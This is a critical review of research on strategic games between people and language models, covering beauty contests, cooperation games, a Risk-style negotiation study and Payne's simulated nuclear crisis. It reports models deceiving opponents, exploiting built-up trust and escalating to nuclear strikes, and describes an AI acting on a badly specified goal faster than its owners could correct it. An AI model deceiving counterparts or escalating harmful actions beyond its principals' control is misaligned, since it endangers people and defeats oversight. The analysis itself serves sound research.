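A player can reason perfectly and still choose badly if she is wrong about her opponent. Suppose firm A overestimates firm B's rationality. A expects B to pursue profit and therefore not match a price cut, so A cuts its price. But B's managers match every cut out of habit, and A earns 20 instead of the 40 it would have earned by keeping its price unchanged.

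A misreading lowers a player's average payoff only if it changes the player's choice. If A puts the chance of a match at 10% and it is really 40%, cutting is still right, because the chance is below one half. If the chance is really 70%, cutting earns 32 on average, 8 less than not cutting.

People can play differently against a machine than against a person without misreading the machine. They may correctly expect it to play differently and adjust sensibly, or they may expect the same play from both but mind cheating a machine less. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know what people expected and how the machine played, and few experiments have measured both.

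### People expect language models to reason further

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-person beauty contest, a game in which each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. They played first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who guessed 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

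Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 on average. More than a third guessed higher, but only by about 7. Students who had reasoned well about the game in other tasks seemed more likely than the rest to guess 0 against the models, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

Eleven students guessed 0 against the models, and Barak and Costa-Gomes asked them why. Six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. The second reason is odd, because the players would share the prize equally if they all picked the same number, whatever it was.

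The order of play weakens the result somewhat. Every student faced people first, so some may have guessed lower later because they had thought about the game longer. In one of the four sessions, the contest against people was the students' first task. Without that session, the gap between the average guesses shrinks from 6 to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

The students were wrong about ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Claude 2, which both guessed 50. The mistake was harmless because any guess below 50 would have won. A student who guessed 0 brought the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. If one of the models had guessed 30 instead, a guess of 0 would have lost to it, but a guess of 20 would have won.

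The students' expectations would suit later models better, since all five that Alekseenko and colleagues tested guessed far below 50 on average.

People don't always play differently against machines. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. More than 200 people entered the first tournament. Language models joined the second, and in the third they submitted as many strategies as people did. The human entrants could submit a different strategy each time but hardly changed theirs.

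Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people reasoned from the rules of the game and treated the models much like human opponents. Some entrants may also have resubmitted a strategy to save effort, since they were volunteers playing mainly for a signed book. It was also harder to know how to adjust. Someone who expects clever opponents in a beauty contest knows to guess lower, but in this game it's unclear which states should get more trips. The best entrant won both the first and second tournaments with the same division of trips, and people took all of the top ten places in the second.

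### The machine penalty

In cooperation games, people have often treated machines worse than they treat each other, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a person, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Lower expectations can't explain the difference, so the participants seem to have cared less about how the machine fared.

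Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation changes how people treat a machine. They had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with another participant. Each round paid both players 30 if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so players could expect four more on average. If a player defected against a cooperating partner who then defected for the rest of the game, the player gained 7 immediately but lost 13 in each later round, for a total loss of 52 on average in those rounds.

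| Partner | Opportunity to chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

One chat before each game made people much more cooperative, and further chats had almost no additional effect. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, with or without chat, so the change was mainly in people's behavior. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because GPT-5.2 did what it said it would do and rarely defected first, which left little cooperation to restore later.

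The participants who couldn't chat often chose badly. They cooperated in only 58% of opening rounds, although GPT-5.2 did so almost every time. Its play closely resembled tit-for-tat. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns about 105 a game here, compared with 150 for always cooperating.

It is hard to justify the defections as caution. Suppose the partner will either always defect or cooperate until betrayed and then always defect, and *q* is the probability of the second strategy. A player who also uses the second strategy earns 68 + 82*q* on average, while one who always defects earns 85 + 20*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 17/62, or about 27%. A participant who understood these payoffs and cared only about money should have defected throughout only if she was very pessimistic about GPT-5.2's willingness to cooperate.

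Some participants may have misread GPT-5.2 by expecting it to defect, and others by expecting it to let them get away with exploiting it. Or they may have wanted to beat the machine even if that left them worse off. The experiment did not measure what participants expected, so it can't separate these explanations. People learned from experience, which hints that misreading played a part. Without chat, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

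### Do people reciprocate with machines?

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used when they could chat before every round. Against another person, tit-for-tat was the most common, at 40%, while unconditional cooperation accounted for 15%. Against GPT-5.2, unconditional cooperation was the most common, at 40%, and tit-for-tat disappeared.

If people did stop making their cooperation conditional, they may have read the machine correctly, because there is little need to threaten a partner that hardly ever defects first. But someone who always cooperates and someone who plays tit-for-tat make the same moves until the partner defects. Only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection by either player, so the estimates rest on little evidence, and many people may have had no occasion to retaliate. The fall in tit-for-tat was statistically clear, while the rise in unconditional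 cooperation fell just short of significance.

Another weakness in the comparison between partners is that the participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were at Lancaster, while those who played another person, or played GPT-5.2 without chat, were at Birmingham. A difference between the universities is unlikely to explain the jump from 49% to 84%. It could more easily explain why people cooperated 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, a gap that shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

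The results suggest that people who can talk to a machine cooperate with it about as much as with a person. But nobody played another person without chat, so the results don't show whether talking closed a gap in cooperation between machines and people or whether there was no gap to begin with.

### Does the label matter by itself?

GPT-5.2 plays differently from a human partner, which can obscure the effect of knowing that a partner is a machine. Researchers can isolate that effect by changing only the partner's label. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, did this with 236 people. Each group of four contained three people and a simple program, which was described as either a person or an AI. The groups played ten rounds of a game like the one that Teo gave language models. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and each token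 put into the shared pot paid 0.375 to every player.

Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the program had. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an average effect larger than 5 tokens. People responded to how much the group had given in the previous round. The label also made no clear difference in a single Prisoner's Dilemma played afterwards.

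This is good evidence that a label need not disrupt a group, but the players saw only the group's total contribution. The program, which was the fourth member, sometimes gave everything, sometimes gave nothing, and sometimes matched the group's average. These differences had no clear effect on people's contributions, so it isn't surprising that players didn't react to the program's label either.

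Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found a machine penalty when people believed that all their partners were machines. Having other people in the group may therefore protect cooperation, since anyone who gives less to spite the machine also hurts those people. In the Makovi study, letting players punish one another raised cooperation but did not close the gap, while letting them both punish and reward closed it.

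A label can matter more when a person faces one partner and sees each of its moves. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of three supposed opponents: a person, a program following fixed rules, and a language model. The label affected most of the measures of cooperation, though the sample was small. All three opponents were GPT-4 Turbo, so differences in ability can't explain the effect. The participants may have held mistaken expectations or felt differently about each kind of partner.

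### Do language models overrate people?

Researchers know much less about what language models predict people will do. According to *BehaviorBench*, most studies of how well models play economic games test them against other models, and few use records of human play. Teo reports that recent studies find that more capable models reason towards the Nash equilibrium and away from what people do. A model that predicts people will reason as it does would then overestimate them, and its error could grow as its own reasoning improved.

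The beauty-contest results from Alekseenko and colleagues allow a rough check of whether models read their opponents correctly. A guess below the winning number suggests that a model overrated its opponents, and a guess above it suggests that the model underrated them.

| Human opponents | Models that guessed too low | Models that guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 5 | 0 |
| First-year economics students | 1 | 4 |
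| Conference audience | 2 | 3 |

The models misjudged people, but not always by assuming too much rationality. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low against all three groups. The other models overestimated the rationality of Nagel's students but underestimated that of at least one other group.

A model's guess does not reliably show what it expects others to guess, because it may recall a famous answer or fail to act on its own prediction. A better test would be to have the model predict the group's average before guessing. If the prediction was too low, the model overestimated the group's reasoning. If the prediction was accurate but the model still guessed 0, it understood its opponents but failed to act on that understanding.

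There is no good evidence yet on whether the newest models overestimate people's reasoning. Developers have replaced the models in Alekseenko's tests. Better reasoning could move their successors' choices closer to the equilibrium, or help them predict that ordinary people stop after a step or two.

### Bargaining with machines

A negotiator must predict which offers the other side will accept and which promises it will keep. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a conquest game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private and send troops to help an opponent, but nothing forces them to keep a deal.

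Forty people played a total of 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a language model, which they called a reference agent, in the person's place. They drew each reference agent at random from six models, including GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1. They also separately tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six.

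| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People won almost twice as often as the reference agents, walked away from more negotiations and rarely promised troops to an opponent. They also made simpler deals, averaging 1.5 separate agreements in each, compared with 2.3 for the reference agents. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference in agreements kept was statistically significant only against Gemini.

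Tough bargaining can't be the whole reason people won. Gemini won about as often as they did, even though it accepted offers more readily than the reference agents and promised more troops. It may have made up for this by choosing better moves on the board or better partners.

To find out which habits affect winning, O'Neill and colleagues gave the reference agents different instructions and had them play from 162 starting positions. They also tested whether negotiating matters by banning it in one test and telling the agent to negotiate with a single opponent in another.

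| Change to the agent | Games won | *p*-value against unchanged agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Deal with one opponent only | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek more troops from opponents | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when useful | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The agents told to bargain harder accepted far fewer first offers but closed as many deals as before, which means their opponents usually gave way. The agents told to deceive sent deceptive messages in 83% of their negotiations, up from 21%, judging by the private reasoning they wrote before acting. They also kept fewer agreements.

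These gains are encouraging, but with three attempts at improvement and *p*-values this close to 0.05, at least one could be partly luck. The agents that sought more troops received almost twice as many promises of troops per deal, but they also promised more in return, whereas people promised hardly any. The agents were never told to promise less or to make simpler deals, so some of the human habits remain untested.

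All the changed agents played against other language models, which tend to accept offers. Harder bargaining might work less well on people, who more often refuse a deal altogether. The published instructions identify the other players only by colour, which gave a model no obvious basis for treating a human opponent differently.

It is also unclear whether the people were adjusting to the machines. They may have noticed that language models agree easily and pressed them for better terms, or they may bargain this way with everyone. Games among four people from the same starting positions would help settle this.

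## Do machines behave like human leaders in a crisis?

Leaders in an international crisis must judge threats and promises much as the players in O'Neill's conquest game did, but with far more at stake and often very little time. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London, long argued that machines would make these judgements in ways no human leader would. He changed part of that argument because of language models, and in 2026 he tested three of them in a simulated nuclear crisis.

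### Why Payne expected machines to surprise people

Payne developed his argument between 2016, when he wrote about AI and strategy with Kareem Ayoub, and 2021, when he published the book *I, Warbot*. His article *Artificial Intelligence* (*Survival*, 2018) contains a short version.

Payne begins with the claim that human strategy is psychological. Leaders rely on heuristics, many of which evolved long before modern weapons. Emotion affects what they want, and they may not know how badly they want something until fighting starts. People also value what they hold more than what they might gain, and gamble more when they are losing. In Payne's view, nuclear weapons changed none of this. Some American theorists of the 1950s and 1960s hoped that leaders could manage a nuclear conflict through calm calculation, but in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 leaders were confused and afraid, and proceeded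 tentatively. Payne thinks this was not necessarily a weakness.

He argued that machines work differently. An AI pursues the goal its designers give it, without tiredness, fear or wounded pride. It may take shortcuts, but not necessarily the ones evolution gave people. The best-known programs of the time, such as AlphaGo, relied on memory and search and did not infer what their opponents were thinking.

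Payne concluded that machine strategists would surprise both their owners and their enemies. If a government orders an AI to protect the country's reputation for standing firm, the AI might escalate as soon as an incident meets its criteria, before the government can change its mind. It is also unclear whether the AI should follow the original order, the government's present wish or its own estimate of what the government will want later. An enemy might wrongly expect the AI to hesitate where a frightened person would, or to fight hardest for land it already holds.

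A machine can endanger its owner even if it behaves like a person, because any agent with a badly specified goal can surprise the person it works for. Payne compares this problem to that of controlling human subordinates. The danger of surprising an enemy, however, depends on machines being unlike people, because an enemy can use experience of people to predict machines that share human habits.

### How language models changed the argument

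In his later essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Payne gave up the claim that machines don't read minds. Researchers had failed to program human mental shortcuts one at a time, he writes, because the shortcuts all emerge from the same network in the brain. Language offers another route, because people constantly use it to describe each other's aims and motives. A model that learns language may therefore also learn something about minds, even without a body or an evolutionary history.

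Payne also asked a language model whose training data ended in summer 2021 how likely Russia was to invade Ukraine, which it did in February 2022. The model rated an invasion "likely", meaning a probability of 60% to 79%, in nine of ten attempts. It based this partly on Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and it disputed parts of a leading Russia expert's portrait of him.

This is weak evidence. Payne already knew the answer when he chose the question, and nine matching replies show that the model was consistent, not that it was accurate. A fair test would include crises that did not end in an invasion. Payne kept the rest of his argument and still holds that machines have no feelings and are not conscious.

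### A nuclear crisis between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three developers have since released stronger models.

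On each turn, a model assessed itself and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. They picked from 30 described options, each with a score that Payne hid from them.

| Score | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
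| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a formal protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, preparations, a demonstration and a threat |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear attack short of full-scale war |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war, including attacks on population centres |

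The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. Payne also added accidents, which gave any action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

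| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average forecast error | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three games with a deadline.

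With so few games, luck could explain some of this. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, its six losses would include all four of its open-ended games about 3% of the time. The change in its behaviour is clearer. It reached a score of 450 or more in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended appearances (counting both sides when it played itself).

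The deadline may not be the whole cause, because those games also had different and often more frightening scenarios. One included intelligence reports that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. In another, defeat meant the end of the government. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the scenario.

### Did the deadline break GPT-5.2's restraint?

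Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from training in which human raters rewarded its answers, and that a deadline could overcome that restraint. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

A player with a constant dislike of nuclear weapons could show the same reversal. Suppose a win is worth 1, and a player who is behind has a 50% chance of winning if it uses them but subtracts 0.3 because it dislikes using them. Using them is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the player thinks it has a 40% chance of recovering by other means, it will hold back. On the last turn that chance falls to zero, and the same player will use them.

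GPT-5.2 gave much the same reason on the final turn of a contest over mineral deposits, writing that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In the open-ended games, it may have overestimated its chances of recovering, because it usually expected its opponents to be more restrained than they were.

In 2018, Payne expected AI not to share the human tendency to gamble when losing. GPT-5.2 gambled when losing, but this is weak evidence of a human-like bias. The winner of the mineral contest took everything, so a player facing certain defeat had nothing more to lose under the rules.

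### How well did the models read each other?

An average forecast error of 85 points is hard to judge because the steps on the scale vary in size. Near the bottom of the scale, it exceeds the gap between a formal protest (3) and a full-scale assault (80), but among the nuclear attacks it is less than one step. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, so they may reflect little insight into the opponent.

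The models made their most damaging mistakes close to deadlines. In a game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had threatened nuclear action before without following through, but that "desperation may override those constraints". It forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

Gemini made a worse mistake late in another game. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would fight with conventional forces, because GPT-5.2 had so often stopped short of its threats. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into strategic nuclear war. As with firm B after a change of owner, GPT-5.2's past behavior became a poor predictor of its choices once its incentives changed.

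Payne predicted that machines would surprise their enemies because their minds would be alien. In his own simulation, GPT-5.2 did surprise its opponents, but it did so because it behaved differently depending on whether it had time left, as people often do. Such a model could also surprise its owner if the owner had tested it only in crises without a deadline.

### What does the "95%" count?

News reports said the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne's paper uses that figure for two different counts, each 20 out of 21 games.

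| Level reached | Games |
|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+), by at least one side | 21 |
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+), by both sides | 20 |
| 450 or more, by at least one side | 20 |
| 850 or more, by at least one side | 16 |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 3 |

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling in its headline but includes a quotation about tactical nuclear use further down. Signalling can mean as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* instead describes tactical nuclear use, reporting a detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

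Payne describes the 450+ count as tactical nuclear use, but it includes the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no explosion. He notes that a state could make such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and that this happened three times. The count also includes accidents, which could turn a threat into an attack. At most twenty games therefore had a nuclear attack, and the number in which a model chose to launch one may be lower.

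The share of games is also a poor measure of how often models made these choices. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at 450 or above in at most 11% of its actions. The post also objects that accidents could only make actions more severe. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one of those two games and 725 in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

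These are good objections to the headlines and to any claim that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out war. The main finding still holds, because the models treated limited nuclear attacks as an ordinary way to gain ground. Judging by the record since 1945, few human leaders would do the same. But Payne points out that nobody used nuclear weapons in any great-power crisis in that period, so the record can't show how leaders would behave in a worse one.

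### Why did no model give ground?

The models never chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that they may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules and scenarios encouraged escalation, so a player that escalated was partly following instructions. The higher-scoring action gained territory, so a concession always lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. A model couldn't trade its own withdrawal for the opponent's, as negotiators can, and the scoring didn't reward peace. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect. Another stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

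The models sometimes stepped back. In 45 actions, about 7% of the total, they chose to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne counts this as the status quo, but for a side that had already advanced, it would be a withdrawal.

The same rules affect Payne's finding that nuclear threats seldom worked, because a model that answered a nuclear attack with a milder action would lose more territory and so had good reason to match the attack. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes signalling as well as nuclear use. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25% as the figure for actual nuclear use. For actions at 450 or above, the paper itself gives 18% in one place and 4 out of 28, or 14%, in another. The count also misses any threat that worked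 by preventing an attack.

### Was the reasoning spontaneous?

Payne writes that the models attempted deception spontaneously and assessed their opponents "unprompted". But on every turn they had to report how honest the opponent had been, how well it predicted their moves and what it would do next. The models chose what to write in these reports, but the simulation can't show whether they would think about an opponent's beliefs without being asked. Asking for a prediction can also change how a model plays, as it did in Sohail's inspection game.

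The form also influenced how the models justified their actions. A model that acted at or above the level it expected from its opponent had to "explain risk acceptance given the stakes". GPT-5.2 was answering this requirement when it wrote in one game that "the risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes", although the sentence also sounds like a leader steeling himself for a terrible decision.

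Some of the models' apparent personality came from the roles they were playing. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" who cultivated a reputation for unpredictability. Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool, but that phrase comes from Payne's description of the leader it was playing. Payne answers that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is a good reason to think the models differ, but it doesn't show that Gemini came up with the madman strategy itself.

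The models' long memory for betrayal was also part of the design. They normally saw only the last five turns, but if an opponent took a nuclear-level action that went far beyond its signal, the program kept showing them that event. The event's stated weight fell by about 15% a turn, so about a fifth of it remained after ten turns. Payne added this reminder because people remember intense events longer. The program had no similar reminder for acts of restraint.

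When the models mistook accidents for deliberate attacks, they had little evidence to tell the two apart. They saw only the opponent's action, and no model ever told its opponent that an accident had been unintended. Payne compares the mistake to people's habit of blaming someone's character instead of the circumstances, but the models were not necessarily making that error.

### Did the models deceive each other?

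Payne's best evidence of deception concerns Claude. Its low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels. Payne concludes that Claude built trust while little was at stake and exploited it later.

The scoring itself produces some of this pattern. Payne counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. Announcing limited sanctions (20) and then launching air strikes (60) would therefore count as a match, but announcing a nuclear demonstration (250) and then making a nuclear threat (350) would not. Sorting the results by the severity of the action adds to the pattern, because a very severe action can easily exceed its signal but can hardly fall short of it. Sorting by the severity of the signal would be a fairer test.

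A false signal also had limited power to deceive, because neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted. It could mislead the opponent about later turns, but it couldn't hide the action that came with it. On the turn that ended one game with GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes on Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, and the gap between its signal and its final action came from the accident. Payne nevertheless says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not following through.

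What the models wrote is better evidence. Claude, for example, wrote that a sudden escalation would exploit its opponent's expectation of restraint. This shows that a model can describe a deceptive plan and then carry it out, though it is uncertain how often any of them did so.

### How would people have played?

The simulation had no human participants, so it can't establish whether the models behaved like human leaders. Payne instead compares the models with history and with theories of strategy. He finds support for the ideas of Thomas Schelling, who wrote about threats and commitment, and Herman Kahn, who described escalation as a ladder. But the models were almost certainly trained on writing about both men, and they may reason in those terms for that reason, so their agreement with the theories is poor evidence that the theories are true.

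In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China, and asked them to recommend rules of engagement and then a response. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. In the same year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Newer models have replaced all of those tested in 2024, so these results now matter more as history. Still, Lamparth's design suits the question better than Payne's, because people and models faced the same decisions.

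Even a comparison of this kind wouldn't show how real leaders behave. People in a wargame know that nobody will die, and they usually take part because they want to play. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, observe that games give human players a strong bias towards action. If people in a wargame used nuclear weapons as freely as Payne's models did, that might be an effect of the game.

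*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examines whether an AI system can convincingly play the hostile state in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. A convincing adversary needs to make the mistakes a real government would make, while a good adviser should avoid them, so the habits that help a model play an adversary could make it unsuitable as an adviser.

### Does the escalation come from the models or the game?

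Dustin League and William Dawson of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

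League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which contains a great deal about nuclear threats and much less about how to calm a crisis. Both explanations could be right, since an order to win might lead a model to draw on the aggressive material in its training text. League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's both in the goals and in having no menu of moves. They ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they can't yet separate the causes.

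They propose running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying these two features separately. If the model escalates only when it has a goal to win, earlier studies mostly measured the effect of their own rules. If it escalates in every version, its training is a more likely cause. Further work would have to repeat this with other models, because more runs of the same model measure its bias more precisely without removing it.

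League and Dawson also found signs of recall. In their Napoleonic Wars games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model given a Cold War crisis might similarly repeat what strategists once wrote about such crises. But Payne's models behaved very differently from one another in the same scenarios, which recall of the same Cold War writing can't easily explain.

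### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

Payne doesn't expect anyone to hand nuclear decisions to a language model. He thinks his results matter because governments may use models for advice and because the models' restraint changed so much with the situation.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a reply published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, Leo Keay argues that abstract games are of limited use for understanding how real conflicts escalate. He runs more detailed simulations, including one of a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. In these simulations, countries usually turn to nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a regional war, well before their own survival is in doubt. Nuclear use tends to remain limited, and the most common results are stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

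Keay reports that exercises with human players and his own political and military analysis led him to the same view as his model's simulations about when countries would first use nuclear weapons. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because he gives the model military doctrine, past cases and lessons from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint in every decision. If its conclusions match those of human strategists, they may simply reflect the material he supplied. His results do show that nuclear use doesn't run out of control in every simulation, which is further evidence that a simulation's design affects its outcome.

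Keay would use such simulations to explore how a crisis could develop rather than to predict how it will. This is a more modest aim, but the simulations can still mislead by omitting possibilities. Payne's models never chose a concession in 21 games. A planner who relied on them to explore a crisis would see many ways it could escalate but none in which one side ended it by conceding something, which may be the possibility a president most needs to consider.

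Advising also differs from commanding because a simulated leader's choice takes effect at once, while a real adviser's recommendation goes to people who can question or reject it. Advisers usually have to offer several options, and a model that picks a nuclear strike from a menu might still fairly describe the case for waiting if asked. Lamparth's experiment came closer to advising than Payne's because it asked for recommendations.

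A defence ministry could test a model's advice by presenting the same crisis several times and changing one thing at a time, such as the deadline, the stated goal or the request to forecast the enemy's next move. It could give the same versions to its own officials. If the model recommended force much more often under a deadline, and the officials didn't, the ministry would know before a real crisis began to distrust the model's recommendations to use force when time is short.

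## What changes when people hand a strategic choice to a machine?

Handing a choice to a machine can change the result in two ways. The person has to decide in advance what the machine should do, so she may choose differently from how she would have in the moment, or feel less responsible for what happens. The machine may also make a decision that she would not have made. If a simple program only follows her rule, any change comes from her, because every decision is still hers. A language model told to "maximise profit" adds its own way of deciding.

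### Tying one's own hands

Payne used Thomas Schelling's work on threats to interpret his crisis games. Schelling pointed out that a player can gain by giving up the freedom to choose. Firm B could gain an advantage over firm A this way. Suppose B wants profit and earns 50 when A holds its price.

| Who answers a price cut | A's best move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's managers, after seeing the cut | Cut | 60 | 30 |
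| A program that matches every cut | Hold | 40 | 50 |

As before, A has no reason to believe that a profit-seeking B would carry out its threat to match a price cut. If B instead lets a program match any cut automatically, A can expect only 20 from cutting, so it keeps its price where it is. B earns 20 more because it can no longer choose whether to match, and the program never has to lower B's price.

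This works only if A knows about the program and believes that B can't quietly switch it off. It's also risky because A might cut anyway, perhaps by mistake. If that happens with probability *e*, B earns 50 − 30*e* on average. That is more than 30 as long as *e* is below two thirds, so B can tolerate a lot of mistakes. But if carrying out the threat cost B 10,000 instead of 30, *e* would have to be below 0.2%.

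Automated nuclear retaliation has the same problem. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. Their results suggested that automating a nuclear threat can make it more credible. Automation can still be a worse policy, because a false alarm could start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

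Gans (2025) argues in *AI as Strategist* that a firm run by an AI may find it easier to make credible commitments, such as a commitment to build more capacity, because rivals will expect the AI to stick to its rules. This argument fits fixed programs better than language models, which often did something other than what they had signalled in Payne's crisis games. A machine is a good commitment device when others can see its rule and its owner can't change it, and many machines meet neither condition.

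### Agents that share a burden

Commitment can also help people cooperate. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which six people start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. Everybody keeps their remaining money if the account reaches 120 units; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

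A player who gives her fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference, but only 4 on average if the group fails.

Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five agents to play the whole game for them, or programmed their own by setting how it should respond to the rest of the group. Other groups mixed three people with three agents.

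| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Few participants picked an agent that never gave anything, even though the experimenters identified the agents only by letters. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device. Someone who decides once, before seeing what anybody else does, can't yield to temptation halfway through or stop giving because a free-rider has made them angry.

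The samples are small. Twenty of the 23 groups that delegated reached the target, compared with eight of the 12 that did not delegate. If delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six.

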